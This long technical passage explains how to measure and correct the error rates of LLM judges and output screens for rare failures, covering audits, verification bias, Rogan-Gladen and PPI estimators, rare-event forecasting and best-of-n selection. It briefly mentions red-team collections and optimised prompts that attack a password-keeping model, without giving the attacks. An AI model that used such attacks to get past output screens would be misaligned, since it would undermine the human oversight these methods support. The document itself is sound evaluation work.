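LLM judges can do poorly on the rarer class even when their overall accuracy is high, as Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*. The study used SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries with human ratings. The rated part contains 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems for 100 articles (*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, 2026).

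Li and colleagues asked language models to analyse and rate summaries that three developers of summarisation systems had already rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities. They compared the models' ratings, and those of crowdworkers, with the developers' ratings, which they treated as correct. They counted a rating of 1 to 3 as unacceptable. The table gives recall and precision for the unacceptable summaries.

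| Quality | Share unacceptable | GPT-4 recall | GPT-4 precision | Crowdworker recall | Crowdworker precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 40.9% | 48% | 79% | 22% | 46% |
| Relevance | 21.1% | 69% | 44% | 17% | 24% |
| Consistency with the article | 9.6% | 71% | 65% | 17% | 8% |
| Fluency | 7.1% | 43% | 52% | 30% | 9% |

GPT-4 agreed with the developers on fluency about 93% of the time, but a judge that accepted every summary would have agreed about as often. GPT-4 missed more than half of the unacceptable summaries. At the same detection and false-positive rates, it would flag 86 of the 200 failures in the running example, along with about 3,000 acceptable outputs.

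The crowdworkers were worse. When judging consistency, they rejected 22% of the acceptable summaries and only 17% of the unacceptable ones, so their verdicts were less useful than flagging summaries at random. A developer who used them as the reference evaluator would train the proxy on labels that don't help it identify unacceptable summaries.

Rarity explains only part of this. Rarity lowers precision, as the earlier formula shows, but GPT-4's recall was higher on consistency, where one summary in ten was unacceptable, than on coherence, where four in ten were. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 had particular trouble with short summaries and text copied verbatim from the article.

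Combining judges helped only slightly. For each quality, a panel of GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Claude Sonnet scored two or three F1 points higher than its best member at identifying unacceptable summaries. A panel of three weaker models gained at most one point and lost three on coherence. All of these models are old, and the developers' ratings contain errors, since the developers accepted some summaries with spelling mistakes that the models had flagged. Failures were also far more common in the study than in a typical screen, and even the rarest kind made up 7% of the summaries.

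### Substitutes for natural failures

When natural failures are too scarce, a developer can create some. Synthetic failures are examples that a model writes from a description of the fault. Red-team collections come from people or programs that try to make the generator fail and save the attempts that succeed. Seeded failures are sound outputs with a known fault added. For instance, *Beyond Scores* (2026) pairs clean summaries with corrupted versions, using eight kinds of fault and controlling the severity of each.

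Sometimes there is little alternative to creating faulty outputs deliberately. *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (2025) describes a set of quality requirements for summaries of court decisions. The only summaries that failed one of these requirements were empty, so the study could not test whether legal experts would agree about subtler faults of that kind. The paper suggests creating faulty summaries to test this.

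If a screen catches all 59 failures in a synthetic test set, the developer can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of failures produced in the same way. That bound does not apply to natural failures, because the 59 are not a random sample of them. A miss is more informative than a catch, because if the screen passes a synthetic failure that people have confirmed is realistic, the developer has found a real weakness.

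Synthetic cases can be easier than natural ones. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026), classifiers trained on real images had higher recall on hand-picked synthetic images than on matched real ones. A test on the synthetic images alone would have overstated the classifiers' recall on real images.

The gap also affects training, but its size varies. *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers* (2026) trained a classifier to find damage in photographs of plastic containers. When trained only on synthetic defects, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.70 on real ones. Adding 5% of the available real defects to the training set raised this to 0.81, and adding 10% raised it to 0.88. But on a public dataset of textured surfaces, training on synthetic defects worked as well as training on real ones, with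 AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.994 respectively.

In the worst case, a synthetic test gives no sign that a model fails on real data. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) deliberately trained a classifier on correct labels for synthetic data and reversed labels for real data. A developer choosing between models using only synthetic data could not have noticed the classifier's poor performance on real data. This was possible because another classifier could tell the two kinds of data apart with high confidence. All three studies used visual data, so the gap may be larger or smaller for text, but McKenzie and colleagues had a similar problem with telltale words in synthetic conversations.

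A developer can check whether synthetic failures differ from natural ones by training a simple classifier to separate them. If it succeeds easily, one set contains some cue that the other lacks. Even a few natural failures are worth keeping to compare the screen's recall on the two kinds. If a screen catches 59 of 59 synthetic failures but 16 of 20 natural ones, its recall on natural failures is probably between 56% and 94%, and the synthetic result should not raise that estimate.

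An advantage of red-team collections is that the generator really produced the failures. But attackers choose their own targets and methods, so a collection may contain hundreds of variations on one trick. If the red team also uses the proxy to decide which attempts succeeded, the collection will contain only failures that the proxy detects, so it can't show what the proxy misses.

Red-teaming shows where and how a model fails, but not how likely those failures are in use, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*.

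Replaying real conversations gives more representative failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes conversations with an earlier model, removes the last response and has a new model write a replacement. For kinds of bad behaviour whose rates changed by at least half after release, Williams and colleagues had predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. Because both the prompts and the responses are natural, the method is a good source of failures for testing a screen. However, it cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). In a post that Pulse Augur reproduces, OpenAI calls red-teaming and traditional evaluations essential for rare or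 severe risks.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

If a failure is much rarer than one in *n*, a random sample of *n* outputs will almost always miss it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that such a sample cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each prompt by measuring how close the model comes to failing.

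1. Draw a sample of prompts, typically 100 to 1,000, from the same source as the prompts the model will receive in use.
2. For each prompt, estimate *p*, the probability that the model's response is a failure. This takes either many sampled responses or the model's own probability for a particular harmful text.
3. Convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the small values.
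4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log *S* = *aψ* + *b*, where *S* is the share of prompts that score above *ψ*.
5. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert it back to a probability.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log *p* by three quarters. The forecast failure probability is therefore about 2% for the worst of 100,000 prompts and about 11% for the worst of 10 million. A developer who sampled one response to each of the 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no failures.

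Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using forecasts for up to 90,000 prompts. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. These tests mostly used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. Forecasts were also accurate in a smaller test that used sampled responses.

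The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge may not hold if attackers adapt. It also assumes that the highest scores continue along the same line. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* why this second assumption can fail even when the test and real prompts come from the same distribution. If a rare kind of prompt is much more dangerous than the rest and the test sample contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts.

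In one constructed example, a model has to keep a password secret and 0.32% of prompts are specially optimised attacks. A sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no such attack, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. Another test used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. A low forecast is therefore weak evidence of safety, although a high one is still a good reason to act.

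Other methods deliberately sample failures more often than they would normally occur, then correct the estimate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights them to estimate how often the original would produce them. Eshra and colleagues instead estimate the failure rate in steps of increasing severity. If 10% of prompts reach the first level, and 10% of prompts at each level reach the next, then one in 10,000 reaches the fourth. Their method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long responses, but it uses artificially generated prompts, and the researchers warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

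The best choice among these methods depends partly on which errors matter more. Parulekar and Liu compared methods for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, using very small language models. Their method was generally more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted much more.

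These forecasts estimate how many failures the generator will produce, not how many a screen will catch. They also depend on an evaluator that recognises the failures. If that evaluator is the proxy, any kind of failure it misses will appear to have zero probability.

### When a screen is not enough by itself

Suppose a service produces 100 million outputs a year and one in a million is a severe failure, for a total of 100 severe failures a year. A screen with 95% recall on severe failures would miss five of them. To have a 95% chance of missing none in a year, the screen would need a recall of about 99.95%. Showing that recall with 95% confidence would require testing the screen on 5,990 severe failures and catching them all, and the service would take about 60 years to produce that many. A developer could seed that many in an afternoon, but the result would apply only to the kinds of failure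 that were seeded.

A developer can check whether the evidence is sufficient by multiplying the expected number of severe failures by one minus the lower bound on recall. With 100 severe failures a year and a lower bound of 95%, the evidence is consistent with up to five misses a year. If even one would be unacceptable, the developer should not rely on the screen alone, however good its observed recall.

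Sending every output of the risky kind to the reference evaluator removes the proxy's misses, and the cost-based threshold will often favour this when the possible loss is large. But the reference evaluator misses failures too, so the worst failures need a safeguard that works even if no evaluator recognises them. For an AI agent that handles payments, the developer could cap the amount it can transfer or require a person's approval for large transfers. The developer can then use the screen for more common and less severe failures, for which a few misses a year are tolerable.

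## Estimating how many failures got through

A developer who reviews only flagged outputs never sees the failures that the screen passed. In the running example, reviewers find 180 failures in the queue. The screen flagged all of them, so its recall appears to be 100%. Even if all 94,830 passed outputs were failures, the reviewers would still have found the same 180, and the true recall would be 0.2%.

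To estimate recall, the developer also has to review some of the passed outputs. The quality of the estimate depends on how many they review and how they choose them.

### Verification bias

Doctors usually order a definitive test, such as a biopsy, only after a suspicious screening result. This causes an error that medical researchers call verification bias, which makes the screen's recall look too high and its specificity, the share of sound cases that it passes, look too low. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes the same problem when language models select papers for a literature review, because researchers usually determine a paper's eligibility only if the first screening selects it.

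The standard correction, which the statisticians Begg and Greenes published in 1983, is the same reweighting used to estimate recall from the *LongDS-Bench* audit. It scales up the failures found among flagged and passed outputs separately, according to each group's size, and calculates recall from the totals. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with a hypothetical cancer scan of 500 people.

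| Scan result | People | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

The scan had flagged 50 of the 55 cancers that the biopsies found, which suggests a recall of 91%. But doctors biopsied only one in ten of the people with normal scans, so the five cancers found in that group represent about 50. The corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

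The correction assumes that only the screening result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors chose the 40 people with normal scans because of their symptoms, those people were probably more likely than the other 360 to have cancer. Similarly, passed outputs that a developer reviews because users complained about them are not a fair sample of all passed outputs. When several screens can each send an output to review, the developer must account for all their results. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to three screening tests.

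The developer also has to judge both groups by the same standard. If people review the flagged outputs and a weaker language model reviews the passed ones, the model will overlook some failures, and recall will look too high again. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives an example from a study of lung scans. Only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the definitive test, and the researchers used a different standard for the other 74.

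Even when calculated correctly, corrected recall can change a lot if it depends on only a few misses. In the example, if two of the 40 biopsies had found cancer instead of five, corrected recall would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a real study by Dannecker and colleagues of a cervical cancer test, which reported a corrected recall of 100% because it had found no misses. One miss would have reduced the figure to 70%. In a heart-scan study with 32 misses, seven or eight more or fewer would have changed recall by only about three percentage points.

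Confidence intervals may not reveal the problem. A common way to calculate them, the bootstrap, repeats the estimate on many random redraws of the same data. If the data contain no misses, the redraws won't contain any either. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 patients in which 10% had the disease and 10% received the definitive test. The bootstrap's 95% intervals for AUROC contained the true value only 77% of the time.

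### Auditing the passed outputs

The simplest audit sample is a uniform one, in which every passed output has the same chance of selection. Suppose the developer in the running example reviews 1,000 of the 94,830 passed outputs and none fails. With *n* reviews and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

For 1,000 reviews, the bound is about 0.3%, which allows up to 284 missed failures. The reviewers found 180 failures in the queue, so the audit shows only that recall is at least 180 out of 464, or about 39%.

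| Passed outputs reviewed | Most misses compatible with a clean audit | Recall shown | Chance of a clean audit when the screen missed 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 284 | 39% | 81% |
| 3,000 | 95 | 66% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 28 | 86% | 11% |

An audit of 1,000 outputs will probably find no failures even though the screen missed 20. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same difficulty in testing models for rare failures. A sample of 2,000 responses typically contains none, but a count of zero doesn't give the failure rate.

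If the audit of 1,000 finds one failure, the developer estimates that the screen missed 95 and that its recall is 65%, with a lower bound of 29%. If the audit finds none, the recall estimate is 100%. Because a single output can change the estimate this much, the developer should always report the lower bound and the number of failures found.

As in any validation sample, reviewers should not see the proxy's verdict, so it helps to mix audited outputs into the ordinary review queue. The audit still counts only failures the reference evaluator recognises.

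### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Misses are often concentrated just below the threshold, so the developer may want to review more outputs there. Counting the failures found would then exaggerate the miss rate, because the sample contains too many risky outputs. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this. If *π* is the probability that a given output enters the sample,

estimated misses = Σ 1/*π*, summed over the failures found

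An output with a 1 in 10 chance of selection stands for 10 outputs, and one with a 1 in 180 chance stands for 180. The developer has to record these probabilities when drawing the sample.

Suppose that 4,830 of the passed outputs score just below the threshold and contain 16 of the 20 misses, while the other 90,000 contain four. The developer doesn't know where the misses are but suspects they are more common near the threshold, so it splits the 1,000 reviews equally between the two groups.

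| | Just below the threshold | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Passed outputs | 4,830 | 90,000 |
| Missed failures | 16 | 4 |
| Reviews in a uniform audit, on average | 51 | 949 |
| Reviews in the weighted audit | 500 | 500 |
| Outputs that each weighted review stands for | 9.7 | 180 |
| Upper bound if that group has no failures, uniform audit | 276 | 284 |
| Upper bound if that group has no failures, weighted audit | 29 | 538 |

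The weighted audit has an 83% chance of finding at least one miss, compared with 19% for the uniform one. If it finds two misses near the threshold and none elsewhere, the estimate is 19 misses and 90% recall. The standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from 43 to 29. A uniform audit would need about 2,200 reviews to do as well.

The weighted audit checks the low scores less thoroughly, so the upper bound on misses there rises from 284 to 538. Finding one failure in the 500 reviews of low-scoring outputs would add 180 to the estimated number of misses and cut estimated recall from 90% to 47%. If four of the misses were near the threshold and 16 were among the low scores, instead of the reverse, the weighted audit would have a standard error of 54, larger than the uniform audit's.

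Every passed output needs some chance of being selected for checking, however low its score, because the proxy gives low scores to some failures, such as short harmful passages in long texts. Cronin and Vickers describe a similar problem in a study by Punglia and colleagues of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. The study found no cancers among roughly 2,300 men under 60 with very low PSA levels, but doctors seldom biopsy such men. Cronin and Vickers used data from another trial, in which men were biopsied whatever their PSA level, to estimate that the group contained well over 100 cancers.

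Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, measured how much it matters how reviews are divided among groups. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, by the model's stated confidence, then simulated audits with 200 human labels to estimate its accuracy, which was 80.5%. The typical error was 4.6 percentage points when every group got the same number of labels, and 2.5 points when each got labels in proportion to its size. A plain random sample would have an error of about 2.8 points, so equal division was worse than not grouping the answers. Most answers fell into a few groups, and equal division gave too many labels to the small ones.

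The confidence figures did not have to be calibrated, because they were only used to sort the answers into groups, and random sampling within each group kept the estimate unbiased. Variance is lowest when the number of reviews in each group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels (Neyman allocation). The developer doesn't know the standard deviations in advance, but can estimate them from a small pilot audit. In Choi and colleagues' simulation, knowing them exactly would have reduced the error only from 2.46 to 2.41 points.

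### Working back from the share flagged

A developer who already knows the screen's error rates can estimate the base rate of failures without reviewing any new outputs. The share flagged, *s*, consists of flagged failures and false alarms. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate,

*s* = *br* + (1 − *b*)*f*

Solving for *b* gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

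*b* = (*s* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Since *f* is 1 minus the specificity, papers often write it as

*b* = (*s* + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the running example, *s* is 5.17%, recall is 90% and specificity is 95%. The formula returns (0.0517 − 0.05) / 0.85, which is 0.2%, the correct base rate. But the result depends heavily on the specificity.

| Assumed specificity | Estimated base rate | Estimated failures in 100,000 outputs |
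|---|---|---|
| 94.5% | −0.39% | −391 |
| 95.0% | 0.20% | 200 |
| 95.5% | 0.78% | 784 |

Nearly all flagged outputs are false alarms, so the formula estimates a small number of failures by subtracting one large number from another. An error of half a percentage point in the false positive rate is therefore enough to make the estimate negative or almost four times too high. An error in recall matters much less, since assuming 80% instead of 90% changes the estimate only to 0.23%.

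To estimate the base rate to within 0.1 percentage points, the developer would need to measure specificity on about 250,000 outputs that the reference evaluator had confirmed as sound. A plain random sample of about 7,700 outputs would give the same precision without correction. The Rogan-Gladen estimator is therefore a poor choice for rare failures unless the false positive rate is extremely low and well measured.

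The formula is more useful when failures are common, but small labelled samples can still cause the same problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to correct the rates from a judge that checked whether recommended products existed in a catalogue. On Amazon's catalogue, the corrected rates ran from 44% to 65%. On MovieLens, a film catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

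Some researchers replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. Its specificity was 96.8% on pairs with known labels, so it should wrongly call 3.2% of dissimilar pairs similar. Whenever GPT-5.4 called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the estimate was negative and the paper set it to zero. A reader could take that zero as evidence that no similar pairs exist, but it may only mean that the judge's measured error rates were slightly off.

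The confidence interval also has to account for uncertainty in the error rates. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticise the usual practice of treating these rates as known exactly. Rogan and Gladen's original method allows for the uncertainty, but its normal approximation performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* instead recalculated its estimates 10,000 times, each time redrawing the sample of papers and both of the judge's error rates.

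### When corrected comparisons point the wrong way

Developers often want to compare two generators, and they may measure a judge's error rates on one and reuse them for the other. Fiedler (2026) tested this reuse in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using MMLU-Pro, where the correct answers are known. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers by two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

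Fiedler summarised each judge's quality with Youden's J, which is also the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula. As J approaches zero, dividing by it magnifies any error in the other figures. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when marking Qwen's answers but only 0.09 when marking Gemma 3's. Gemma 4 had a similar gap as a judge, with 0.53 and 0.18 respectively.

Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen on these questions. The table gives the difference estimated with Mistral Large as the judge.

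| Method | Estimated difference, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labelled samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made the comparison much worse. The estimated difference had the wrong sign, and the interval did not show the error. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, got the direction right but overstated the difference threefold.

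The shared correction was misleading on mathematics questions, even though J looked safer there. J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and its differences between the two models could have been due to chance. The models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ gave differences of less than one point, with intervals that included the true value. Fiedler therefore treats a low J, or a J that differs between generators, as a warning, but doesn't treat good values as proof that a correction is safe.

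These are two subjects from one benchmark, and the judges had to assess difficult answers in both. But the mechanism is general. A developer who uses error rates from the old generator to estimate a new one's failure rate relies on the same assumption.

Even separate corrections may not settle whether two arms differ. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) compares two arms of an interactive test of language models. An automatic scorer put the difference between them at 11.3 points, and the Rogan-Gladen correction reduced it to 3.2. The main rater, itself a language model, put it at 7.0, so the corrected figure was only slightly closer to the rater's than the raw one. The interval for the corrected figure ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

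### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't estimate recall or the false positive rate. The proxy judges every output, the reference evaluator judges a small random sample, and the sample shows how far the proxy's average is off. With each verdict recorded as 1 for a failure and 0 for a sound output,

estimated failure rate = proxy's average on the unlabelled outputs + average of (reference verdict − proxy verdict) on the labelled outputs

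Suppose a generator writes 10,000 answers to difficult questions, and experts label 500 of them at random. They find 148 failures (29.6%), while the proxy flags 165 of the same 500 (33.0%), so it overstates the failure rate in the sample by 3.4 points. The proxy flags 34.2% of the other 9,500 answers. Subtracting the 3.4 points gives a corrected estimate of 30.8%.

The expert labels alone would give 29.6%, which is also an unbiased estimate, but PPI has a smaller standard error. If the true failure rate is 30% and the proxy has 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, PPI reduces the standard error from 2.0 percentage points to 1.5. Experts would have to label about 950 answers to get the same precision without the proxy.

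PPI can also increase the error. In the running example, 1,000 random labels alone estimate the base rate with a standard error of 0.14 points. Plain PPI raises this to 0.69 points, more than three times the base rate itself, because the false alarms add far more noise than the proxy's verdicts remove. PPI++ avoids this by giving the proxy an adjustable weight *λ*:

estimate = average label + *λ* × (proxy's average on the unlabelled outputs − proxy's average on the labelled outputs)

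With *λ* at 1, this is plain PPI, and with *λ* at 0, it ignores the proxy. The best value depends on how closely the two sets of verdicts vary together. It is about 0.71 for the difficult questions, where the 500 labels become worth about 1,160. For the running example, it is about 0.03, and the proxy makes the labels worth only 3% more. (These figures assume that the developer knows the best *λ*. Estimating it from few labels adds error.)

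### A limit on what the proxy can add

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, calculated the most that any such method can gain. If *ρ* is the correlation between the proxy's verdicts and the reference evaluator's, the proxy multiplies the value of the labels by at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

Labelling more outputs with the proxy cannot raise this limit, which is about two at a correlation of 0.7.

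They then proved that *ρ*² is at most one half when the judge is no better at judging than the evaluated model is at its task. In that case, the proxy can at best double the value of the labels. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Both evaluators give yes-or-no verdicts.
- The developer draws the labelled outputs uniformly at random.
- The estimate is unbiased, and the method uses only the verdicts, without modelling how they depend on the prompt.
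- The judge agrees with the reference evaluator on at least half of the outputs, but on no larger a share than the model gets right.

Dorner and colleagues made the last assumption with new models in mind that are more capable than the models judging them. It also holds for most screens for rare failures, even when the outputs are easy to judge. In the running example, the generator produces sound outputs 99.8% of the time, but the screen agrees with the reference evaluator only 95% of the time. The limit would not apply only if the screen disagreed with the reference evaluator on fewer than 200 of the 100,000 outputs, and it disagrees on 5,010.

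High agreement with the reference evaluator doesn't guarantee that a proxy will improve the estimate. If 0.5% of outputs are failures, a proxy that flags a random 0.5% agrees with the reference evaluator 99% of the time, but its verdicts are uncorrelated with the failures, so they cannot improve the estimate.

In experiments with MMLU and with human preferences between chatbot answers, the best possible gain was usually below two, often well below. With the judge's verdicts, it exceeded two only when much stronger models judged Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead increased the gain, which then also slightly exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B. It still stayed below two for models at least as good as the judge. A judge that makes half as many errors as the evaluated model could raise the limit to four, so PPI may be more useful where checking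 is much easier than answering.

Choi and colleagues reached an even less favourable result for the Rogan-Gladen approach, which uses human labels to measure the judge's error rates. They had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, which gave 56 pairs of judge and evaluated model. The approach needed fewer human labels than marking a random sample of answers in only six of those pairs, and in none of the 56 on a test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but measuring its error rates would have taken four times as many labels as marking GPT-5.5's answers directly. The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, saved about 31% of the labels.

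The calculation by Choi and colleagues favors the judge because it assumes the developer can pick the ideal mixture of correct and incorrect answers to label. It also leaves out the cost of running the judge. When they included that cost, each of the six pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from 9 cents to $21.55.

The limit of two assumes uniform sampling, so a proxy can exceed it by guiding which outputs the reference evaluator reviews. In the running example, reviewing 6,170 random outputs would estimate the total number of failures with a standard error of 55. Reviewing all 5,170 flagged outputs and the weighted audit of 1,000 passed ones takes the same number of reviews but reduces the standard error to 29. Random review would need about 19,000 outputs to match that. This gain depends on the screen catching most failures and on most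 of the missed ones scoring near the threshold.

### Retraining on what the screen already finds

A live screen produces new labels every day. If these come only from flagged outputs, retraining the proxy on them can reinforce a blind spot.

In the earlier breakdown, the screen caught only one of 12 failures in long outputs. If there are 1,000 long outputs, 1.2% of them are failures, six times the overall base rate. But the screen flags about 50 long outputs, and only one of those is a failure, so the review records show a failure rate of 2% for flagged long outputs, compared with 3.5% for flagged outputs in general. A proxy trained on these records will learn that long outputs are safer and give them lower scores, so fewer long failures will reach the reviewers and the next training set.

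The effect is worse if the developer treats every passed output as sound. The 11 missed long failures then enter the training set labeled as sound, which directly trains the proxy to pass them. Recall measured on flagged outputs would still be 100% after each round.

Adding the audited outputs to the training set, weighted by the inverse of their selection probabilities, makes the set more representative of the traffic. At 1,000 reviews a month, though, the audit will find few failures. For each one, the developer can look for similar outputs among those that passed, or create variations, and train the proxy on these as well. These extra failures cannot be included in the recall estimate because they were not randomly sampled.

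### Old error rates after a change

Any correction that reuses measured error rates depends on those rates still applying. *From case counts to probability sampling*, which simulates a year of epidemic surveillance, states that the Rogan-Gladen estimator is unbiased in large samples only if the test's characteristics stay constant. A screen's error rates can change when the developer installs a new generator, retrains the proxy on a new teacher's verdicts, or rewrites the policy, or when users start asking for different things.

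The number of failures found is not enough to show whether the screen's recall has changed. Suppose reviewers find 120 failures in a month instead of 180. The generator may have improved and now produce only 133 failures, of which the screen still catches 90%. Or it may still produce 200, while recall has fallen to 60%. A monthly audit of 1,000 passed outputs would find an average of 0.14 misses in the first case and 0.84 in the second, so one month's audit could not distinguish them. Over a year, the averages would be about 2 and 10.

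Rerunning the screen on a stored set of known failures shows a drop in recall sooner than a random audit does. If the screen used to flag 45 of 50 and now flags 30, its recall on those kinds of failure has fallen. The stored set cannot reveal new kinds of failure, so the developer still needs the random audit.

For a service that produces 100,000 outputs a month, a reasonable schedule might be as follows.

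| When | Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Share flagged, distribution of scores and missing verdicts, by length and language | Changes in traffic and technical faults |
| Every week | Review about 250 passed outputs, with some from every score range | New kinds of miss |
| Every month | Run the screen on the stored failures | Lower recall on known kinds of failure |
| Every quarter | Pool the weekly audits and calculate recall with its lower bound | A gradual fall in recall |
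| Before retraining the proxy or changing its threshold | Compare the old and new screens on the stored failures and on recent audited outputs | Failures that only the old screen catches |
| After a change of generator | Label new random samples of flagged and passed outputs, and stop using the old error rates | Different error rates on the new outputs |
| After a change of policy or reference evaluator | Relabel the stored failures and a sample of earlier audited outputs | A different definition of failure |

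The quarterly audit would contain about 3,000 outputs. If the developer draws them uniformly and none fails, the developer can conclude that recall is at least about 66%. Pooling several quarters raises that bound, but only if the error rates stayed the same, so the developer should start a new pool after any major change.

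## Using the proxy to choose among outputs

A developer can also use a proxy to improve what users receive. The system can write several answers to each prompt and deliver the one with the highest score (best-of-*n* selection), or keep generating answers until one passes the screen. A third method is to train the generator to produce answers that score well. All three methods favour outputs with good scores, including those the proxy overrates.

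### Why the top score exaggerates

When a proxy is used to pick the best answer, a high score marks a good answer rather than a likely failure, as it would in screening. Each score combines the answer's true quality with an error. If four answers are equally good, the top score goes to the one the proxy overrates most. If they differ in quality, the winner tends to be both better than average and overrated. This happens even when the proxy's errors average zero across all answers.

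Suppose that quality and score both follow a normal distribution among the answers to a prompt, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let *r*, which stood for recall earlier, be the correlation between them. An answer with score *s* then has an expected quality of *rs*, so

expected true gain from the best of *n* = *r* × expected maximum of *n* draws

| Answers per prompt | Apparent gain (expected top score) | True gain at *r* = 0.27 | True gain at *r* = 0.70 |
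|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.68 | 1.76 |

A perfect proxy would deliver the full apparent gain, but with a correlation of 0.27, the developer gets about a quarter of it. Going from 4 answers to 100 requires generating 25 times as many answers and adds 1.48 standard deviations to the top score, but only 0.40 to the quality. Choosing among 4 answers with a proxy whose correlation is 0.70 would improve quality more than choosing among 100 with the weaker one.

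### A good correlation and poor choices

The correlation in this formula has to be measured among answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how far it can be from the correlation that developers usually report. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each. Three came from Llama 3.3 70B, one of them with different instructions, and the fourth came from a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its choices with reference scores included in the data.

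Over all the answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, when guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Landesberg's main measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random choices)

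GPT-5's recovery was 21%. In the normal model, recovery equals *r*, so the prediction would have been 27%.

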